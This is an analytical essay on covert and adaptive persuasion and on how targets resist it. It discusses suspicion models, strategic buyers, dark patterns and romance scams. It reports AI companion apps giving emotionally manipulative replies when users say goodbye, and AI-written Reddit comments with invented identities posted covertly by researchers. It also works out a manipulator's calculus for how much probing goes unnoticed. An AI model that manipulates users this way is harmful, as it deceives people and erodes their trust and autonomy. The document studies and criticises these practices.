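Neither Johari and Schmit's model nor Pan and colleagues' model includes persuasion knowledge, because the user in the first and the merchant in the second never consider why the platform's behaviour keeps changing. The user reacts to how far an action goes and not to the pattern of actions. The merchant has a fixed level of bias and sees the rule behind each warning, but doesn't ask what the sequence of rules is for.

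Suppose, in the merchant example, that the marketplace has learned that her bias level is 0.70 and sends its 400 warnings. She then realises that it has been testing how many false alarms she will put up with, and her level drops to 0.50. The best rule would now send 316 warnings, almost all correct. But under safe exploration the marketplace treats her level as fixed, so it goes on sending about 400, and she ignores every one. If her level halved to 0.35, even perfectly accurate warnings would raise her estimate to only 51 per cent, and she would never check anything. Halving a message's effect on a target's belief can therefore remove its entire effect on a yes-or-no decision.

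Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, modelled suspicion directly. They point out that manipulation by trial and error usually assumes the victim won't change her behaviour in the meantime, for instance because she gets irritated. The problem in their simulations is harder than irritation, because the manipulator thinks one step further ahead than the victim can imagine.

In one game, a sender divides a sum of money over 12 rounds and a receiver accepts or rejects each offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. The receiver believes that senders are either self-interested, in which case rejecting low offers makes them offer more, or random, in which case rejecting achieves nothing. A cleverer sender exploits this belief by opening with a generous offer that a self-interested sender would be unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that he is random, so when he then cuts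 his offers sharply, she accepts them.

In Alon and colleagues' model, the receiver compares the sender's behaviour with what she would expect from the kind of sender she believes he is. If the two don't match, she stops trusting her beliefs about him and switches to a defensive policy, such as refusing to play on, even when this leaves her worse off. She can do this without understanding how he is manipulating her. In their simulations, this threat deterred the sender and led to more equal outcomes. A vague suspicion may therefore protect a customer who can't name any sales techniques, as long as she is willing to leave.

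A sender who knows about this check can still manipulate the receiver within the bounds of what she considers normal, though with less freedom. If the check is too sensitive, she will see deception everywhere, which Alon and colleagues suggest as a possible model of conspiratorial thinking. They tested computer programs rather than people, and a program can compare 12 offers with its expectations more reliably than a tired customer can.

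### A target who feigns

A target who notices the probing can also stay and give misleading answers. Economists have studied this in repeated sales, where a seller offers the same buyer a price in every round and learns from whether she accepts. Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton showed in 2003 that if she answers truthfully, the seller can learn her limit with regret (revenue lost compared with always charging that limit) of order log log T over T rounds. Pricing slightly too high loses the sale, which is worse than the small loss from pricing slightly too low, and safe exploration relies on the same asymmetry.

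Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, asked what happens if the buyer knows that the seller is learning. Suppose a service is worth $100 a month to the buyer. The seller starts at $90, lowers the price by $10 each time she refuses, and keeps the price there once she accepts. If she is truthful and accepts at once, she gains $10 a month. If she refuses five times and accepts at $40, she gains nothing for five months and $60 a month from then on. Both strategies gain her $60 by the end of the sixth month, and after that refusing gains her $50 a month more. Amin and colleagues note that buyers can mislead sellers with better learning algorithms more quickly, because those sellers adapt sooner to what the buyer seems to want.

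The defence works only if the buyer is patient. Amin and colleagues prove that if she values future gains as much as present ones, any learning seller's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so he never really learns. He can still learn if she cares much more about the present. For example, a customer whose car has just broken down can't spend weeks pretending not to want a new one.

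Sellers can also discourage a buyer from rejecting prices she would really accept, and *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) describes an algorithm designed to do this. Drutsa (2017), in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions*, explains one method, which is to repeat a refused price for several rounds so that a buyer who falsely refuses it misses several purchases. He shows that with suitable pricing, regret of order log log T is possible even against a feigning buyer, provided she discounts the future. An impatient buyer therefore loses most of the advantage of noticing that the seller is learning from her responses.

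The models assume that the seller announces his algorithm, so these buyers know exactly which one he uses. Real targets would have to work it out, and in the bookshop experiment most people didn't notice that the chatbot was persuading them. Feigning is probably a defence more for professional buyers and experienced negotiators than for ordinary customers.

### When probing pays

None of these papers offers a simple rule for when a persuader should probe someone who may notice. The following rule does not come from the literature. It is a new rearrangement of the earlier formula for the average effect, and it needs three numbers:

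- g is the share by which probing raises the later effect if the target notices nothing. A pitch that becomes 10 per cent stronger has g = 0.1.
- q is the chance that she notices the probing.
- s is the share of the effect that remains if she does. If noticing halves the effect, s = 0.5, and if it causes backfire, s is negative.

Let the standard pitch have an effect of 1, and suppose that nobody notices it. The adapted pitch has an effect of 1 + g on people who don't notice and s(1 + g) on people who do. Its average effect is:

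(1 − q)(1 + g) + qs(1 + g) = (1 + g)(1 − q(1 − s))

Probing pays if this is greater than 1. Solving for q gives:

q < g ÷ ((1 + g)(1 − s))

The table shows the highest chance of noticing at which probing still breaks even:

| Gain from probing (g) | A fifth of the effect lost (s = 0.8) | Half lost (s = 0.5) | All lost (s = 0) | Backfire half as strong (s = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 10% | 5% | 3% |
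| 10% | 45% | 18% | 9% | 6% |
| 50% | Always pays | 67% | 33% | 22% |
| 100% | Always pays | 100% | 50% | 33% |

The earlier estimates from the chatbot experiments, a 5 per cent gain with half the effect lost, correspond to the 10 per cent limit in the first row.

The rule covers the whole period of probing, so many inconspicuous attempts can add up to a high q. If each attempt has the same independent chance h of giving the persuader away, n attempts give q = 1 − (1 − h)^n. Assuming that noticing halves the effect, this is how many attempts he can make before probing stops paying:

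| Chance of noticing each attempt | If the gain is 10% | If the gain is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 109 |
| 5% | 3 | 21 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 |

In the earlier example, the persuader needed 20 attempts to choose fairly reliably between two tactics by trial and error. For a gain of 10 per cent, this is just too many even if each attempt has only a 1 per cent chance of being noticed. For a gain of 50 per cent, he could make 20 attempts at a 5 per cent chance each and come out slightly ahead. These calculations treat the gain as fixed, although a persuader who stops after three attempts will have learned less than one who makes 20.

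Probing also takes time that the persuader could have spent persuading. If it uses a share c of the conversation and the effect is proportional to the time left, the average effect becomes (1 − c)(1 + g)(1 − q(1 − s)). In a conversation of seven turns, a single turn spent only on probing reduces the effect by a seventh. Even if nobody noticed the probing, the gain would have to exceed about 17 per cent to make up for the lost turn. A salesman avoids much of this loss when his questions also build rapport.

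### The most that resistance to probing can cost

The same accounting shows that the amount a manipulator can lose through reactance and other resistance to probing is limited. If nobody noticed the probing, he would achieve 1 + g. If people might notice, he can instead give everyone the standard pitch and achieve 1, so he never has to lose more than g, however angry people would be if they caught him probing. His exact loss is the smaller of g and (1 + g)q(1 − s).

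A manipulator can lose at most the value of the individual knowledge he gives up, so resistance to probing does him serious harm only when that knowledge is very valuable. If it raises his effect by 5 per cent, losing it lowers the effect at most from 1.05 to 1. In Pan and colleagues' example, the marketplace would fall from 0.333 checks per order to the 0.250 it gets with accurate warnings alone, a loss of a quarter. In Johari and Schmit's uniform case, the loss reaches a half because users differ so much in what they tolerate.

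The limit also applies when the target feigns reluctance. A seller who charges the same price in every round, whatever the buyer does, gives her no reason to mislead him by refusing a price she is willing to pay. However, he loses the chance to learn the most she would pay.

The limit holds only if the manipulator can still persuade the target without probing and without being noticed. People often notice a standard pitch too, and the resistance this causes is an additional loss that the manipulator can't avoid by giving up probing. A target may also refuse to listen to anyone who hasn't first asked about her needs, in which case the standard pitch achieves less than 1 and the limit rises. The calculation excludes complaints, bad reviews and legal penalties.

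Finally, the manipulator has to choose correctly before he starts. If he wrongly expects nobody to notice, he can lose far more than g. Suppose probing would gain him 5 per cent if nobody noticed, but half of his targets notice and move in the opposite direction with half the force. His average effect is then 0.26 times that of the standard pitch. He can't simply go back to the standard pitch with the people who noticed, because they now know what he is doing.

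## Covert and pushy persuasion in real use

In most experiments, participants stay because the researchers pay them to. A real customer who catches a salesman testing her can walk out, complain to his employer, warn other buyers or demand her money back. The models of abandonment include only the first response, and the others could cost him far more than one sale. Researchers who observe persuasion in real use can see some of these responses, but they have trouble counting people who never noticed an attempt and people who noticed and left without saying why.

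### Secret AI comments on a debating forum

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a comment convincing enough to reconsider awards it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in these debates without telling anyone on the forum, using accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. The researchers have remained anonymous. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their unpublished summary, describes the method.

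The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. For personalised replies, an AI model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The third kind came from a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas. Each time, the software drafted 16 replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and the winner appeared on the forum after a delay, usually of about 15 minutes.

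The personalisation therefore relied on existing records, which someone can consult without the target seeing. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments on 1,061 posts. They averaged fewer than two comments per post, so they had little opportunity to try one tactic after another on the same person.

They also invented identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments after the forum's moderators released them. An AI model sorted the comments, and people checked samples of its work. In 43 per cent of the comments, the account claimed an identity or experience of its own. The analysis counted 46 per cent as referring to the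 reader's identity, but this probably overstates how often the comments were tailored, since one was counted because it mentioned teenagers.

The Zurich researchers report that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. Users could have noticed a difference, since Jaidka and Ahmed found that the comments cited outside sources and disagreed with the poster far more often than human comments in earlier studies of the forum. But the lack of public accusations doesn't mean that nobody was suspicious, because someone who doubted a comment could have ignored it or deleted the post. Reddit's spam filters did eventually hide the activity of 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata, a website that seems to have republished another outlet's report.

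### Why the Reddit results carry little weight

Personalised replies earned a delta on 18.0 per cent of posts, generic replies on 16.8 per cent and replies in the forum's own style on 9.0 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for human comments. These numbers come from a short summary that no journal has reviewed, and the University of Zurich told reporters that the full results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

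The largest problem is that the researchers excluded every post that its author later deleted, removing 55 per cent of the cases and leaving 478 of 1,061. If people who disliked a reply were more likely to delete their post, the success rates are too high. In the extreme case where no deleted post had earned a delta, and people deleted posts equally often in each group, the 18 per cent would fall to about 8. Anyone who noticed the persuasion and quietly left would probably also be missing.

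The delta is also a loose measure of persuasion. Posters give it to publicly acknowledge a good argument, and nobody checked whether they still held their new view a week later. Some forum members questioned whether the researchers could be sure that all the posters were human.

The comparison between personalised and generic replies is fairer than the one with human comments, because posts were randomly assigned to receive one kind or the other. The rate was 1.2 percentage points higher for personalised replies, or about 7 per cent of the generic rate, which is close to the 5 per cent gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found in their political experiments. But the confidence interval for each rate is more than 10 points wide, so the Reddit results are also consistent with a much larger gain or a loss.

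### What happened when the forum found out

During the four-month experiment, the researchers faced few consequences beyond some blocked accounts. More serious consequences followed after they revealed the experiment themselves, contacting the moderators on 17 March 2025, when the study had ended. The moderators told the forum on 26 April, in an announcement that named the accounts and drew about 1,500 comments. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer said the company was considering legal action. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the project had yielded important insights at minimal risk.

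A real manipulator would not have written to the moderators or had a university ethics commission they could complain to. The reaction shows how angry people can become when they learn about covert persuasion, but it offers little evidence of how likely they are to discover it without a confession.

Some of the harm fell on people who had done nothing wrong. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. One reader of Retraction Watch wrote that they would become "unpersuadable" if AI comments became common. A single anonymous comment doesn't show how most people would react, but the resistance it describes would affect every honest person on the forum.

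Other researchers also had reason to worry, because they need the cooperation of communities like this one. The moderators had helped more than a dozen research teams and said they would keep helping teams that asked first. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert and two colleagues at the Coalition for Independent Technology Research publicly called the experiment unethical, which also distanced their own profession from it.

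### Apps that object when people say goodbye

AI companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and most earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user tries to leave. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, between 11 and 23 per cent contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

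De Freitas and colleagues tested six apps 200 times each, with GPT-4o playing the user. GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers judged the app's reply. The reply was emotionally manipulative in 59 per cent of cases on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai, an average of 37.4 per cent. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never gave a manipulative reply, so a companion app can evidently work without them. The test doesn't show whether the companies wanted their chatbots to behave this way or the chatbots picked it up in training.

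To test whether the replies worked, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Each person received a randomly assigned reply and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange from an imaginary app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it and to speak badly of it.

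| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Hostile answers | Would stop using the app | Would speak badly of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | not coded | 46 | 35 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 4% | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 63 | 33% | 74 | 67 |
| Demands an answer first | 55 | 11% | 60 | 52 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 6% | 48 | 39 |
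| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 21% | 70 | 62 |

Every tactic kept people longer than a neutral goodbye did. The hint at something left unsaid was the most effective, and it didn't make people more inclined to leave the app or criticise it. The needy reply added the least time and did nearly the most damage. In the bookshop experiment, the chatbot was about half as effective when it tried to avoid notice, but the company here faces no such trade-off because its most effective tactic is also the one people mind least.

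People rated the hint as clearly more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, but noticing the tactic did not by itself make them want to leave. Noticing it may still make the tactic less effective. According to a 2026 summary of the research in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, people who perceived manipulative intent were less likely to stay because they were curious.

The table gives hostile answers as a share of the people who wrote at least one more message after the app's reply. About three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. One offered to come back after eight that evening, even though the chatbot had just written that it grabbed them by the arm.

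People angered by a reply sent more messages and wrote more words, often to tell the chatbot off, but anger didn't explain how long they stayed. An app that learned by trial and error which replies drew the most messages would therefore record some of its users' reactance as success. It would keep using the tactic until those users left, and might never connect their departure with the farewells.

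Whether they would really disappear is uncertain. The ratings reflect what people said they would do with an imaginary app they had no relationship with. The neutral goodbye in that experiment was also curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), so a tactic that did no worse might still do worse than a friendly farewell. In the live chats, participants had only just met the companion. De Freitas and colleagues found no difference between conversations of 5 and 15 minutes, but neither is much like a six-month friendship. Only the companies can see whether users who get such replies cancel sooner, and users seldom explain why they delete an app.

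In one case, the research unintentionally led targets to warn each other. A participant posted a screenshot of the chatbot's farewell on Reddit, and other participants joined in, calling their own chatbots clingy or possessive. The first thread drew 25 comments. By comparing experiences, participants could see that the behaviour was a pattern, even though each had seen only one conversation.

### Designs that trick people into signing up

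Dark patterns are website or app designs that confuse or pressure people into choices they would not otherwise make. A website might hide the button for refusing an offer or keep asking until the visitor gives in. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered Americans a dubious identity-theft protection service and let them believe they would pay for it with their own money. Some saw a plain offer, while others saw a mild or an aggressive set of dark patterns.

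The mild set roughly doubled the share of people who signed up and caused little backlash. The aggressive set roughly quadrupled that share but also made people angry, so which design looks better depends on whether it is judged by sign-ups or by anger.

Suppose a plain offer gets 100 sign-ups from 1,000 visitors, so the mild design gets 200 and the aggressive one 400. If the aggressive design annoys half of the visitors, it gains 200 more customers than the mild design but annoys 500 people. The mild design is better only if each annoyed visitor costs the company more than 0.4 of a subscription. As in the bookshop example, a loss that large is more likely if the company depends on regular customers.

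The experiment measured sign-ups and anger, but not what people would do afterward. Real customers might find the charge on their bank statement, cancel and demand a refund, which would reduce the gain from both designs. Others would forget about it and go on paying for years. It is also unclear whether people who weren't angered by the mild design noticed the persuasion and didn't care, or never noticed it.

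University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes a later experiment that tested whether people could resist such designs when they tried. Strahilevitz and three colleagues built an imitation video-streaming site and had more than 1,700 people go through its sign-up process, which included six privacy choices. The researchers told half of the participants to protect their privacy as well as they could. Several of the dark patterns, such as repeated requests to reconsider, still led people in this half to give up more privacy than they otherwise would have. These participants had a clear goal, but nobody had told them which features of the site would work against it. They therefore had less help than the people who received political warnings about what chatbots might be trying to do.

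### Fraud that takes weeks

In a romance scam, a stranger courts someone online for weeks or months before asking for money. This should be a good test of the protective argument, because the scammer has to learn a great deal about the target, who has plenty of time to become suspicious and can stop replying at any time. The most useful figure would be the share of targets who suspected something and continued anyway.

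Complaint records can't show how often suspicion protects people. They leave out those who grew suspicious and left before paying, who have little to report, and those who still believe the story. Suppose 1,000 people become suspicious of a fraudster, and 950 of them stop replying while 50 pay. Another 50 pay without ever suspecting anything. Suspicion protected 95 per cent of the people who felt it, but a survey of the 100 victims would find that half had been suspicious and carried on, which makes suspicion look almost useless. Victims who now know the truth may also remember passing doubts as stronger than they were, or deny having had any.

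Some people who ask for advice online suspect they are talking to an AI but have neither left the conversation nor dismissed the suspicion. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people check whether they are talking to an AI, collected Reddit threads from forums such as r/Scams and r/OnlineDating. In one, a member of a forum for daters over forty asked what others do when they suspect AI, and got 53 comments. The study selected threads about this kind of doubt, so the sample can't show how common it is or how often it protects anyone.

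How much work a fraudster wastes also depends on when the target notices the fraud. If it takes him 40 hours to win someone's trust, a person who sees through him in the first hour saves him the other 39, so he may not mind if his opening message puts off sceptical people. He loses much more when a target becomes suspicious in the last week, after nearly all the work is done, so he has the strongest reason to be careful then.

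### Warnings, and persuaders who can change their name

How much a persuader loses when he is noticed depends heavily on how many targets he has and whether they can warn each other. Suppose he makes 100 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of being noticed. He earns one dollar from each unnoticed attempt. A target who notices pays nothing and never deals with him again.

| Situation | Average earnings |
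|---|---|
| One target, 100 attempts in a row | $63 |
| 100 targets, one attempt each, no warnings | $99 |
| 100 targets in turn, and the first to notice warns all the rest | $63 |
| The same, but he takes a new name after each warning | $99 |

A seller who has only one target loses all his future earnings once he is caught, while a seller with 100 targets loses one sale. A warning that reaches everybody removes this advantage, because the remaining targets then act as if they had caught him themselves. He regains it if he can return under a new name that nobody connects with the old one.

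Real warnings are less effective than the one in the table. Most people who notice a persuasion attempt tell nobody, and those who do speak up reach only some of the other targets, not all of whom believe them. The third row also depends on the persuader approaching people one after another. A chatbot can talk to all 100 at once, in which case a warning comes too late for everyone who has already had the conversation.

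The Zurich researchers used 34 replaceable accounts, but they could not replace their university's name. Losing most of the accounts to a spam filter did not stop the experiment, and nearly all the lasting consequences came through the researchers' association with the university. A companion app similarly has a great many users but only one brand, so a screenshot from one user can put off people who have never opened the app. A husband who manipulates his wife, or an employee who manipulates his only manager, can't replace that person so easily and has far more to lose from being caught once.

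When targets can't tell who is responsible, their distrust spreads to everyone who looks similar. One of the threads in *RealityTest* came from a user of the dating app Bumble whose match had taken them for an AI bot and stopped replying. The harm fell on a genuine person rather than on the fraudsters who had made the match wary. If 50 car dealers in a city share a loss of trust equally, the one who caused it bears only 2 per cent of the loss and so has little reason to stop. In the surveys on political outreach, people's wish to avoid future campaigns suggests that this kind of loss is real.

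Regulation can also spread the burden across a whole industry, since a law against dark patterns applies even to companies that never used them. But it can reach companies that individual customers would never have punished. Strahilevitz helped draft California's privacy rules on dark patterns and is now studying their effects with another team. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the team has found that the rules are working, but companies are exploiting gaps in them and inventing designs that regulators had not anticipated.
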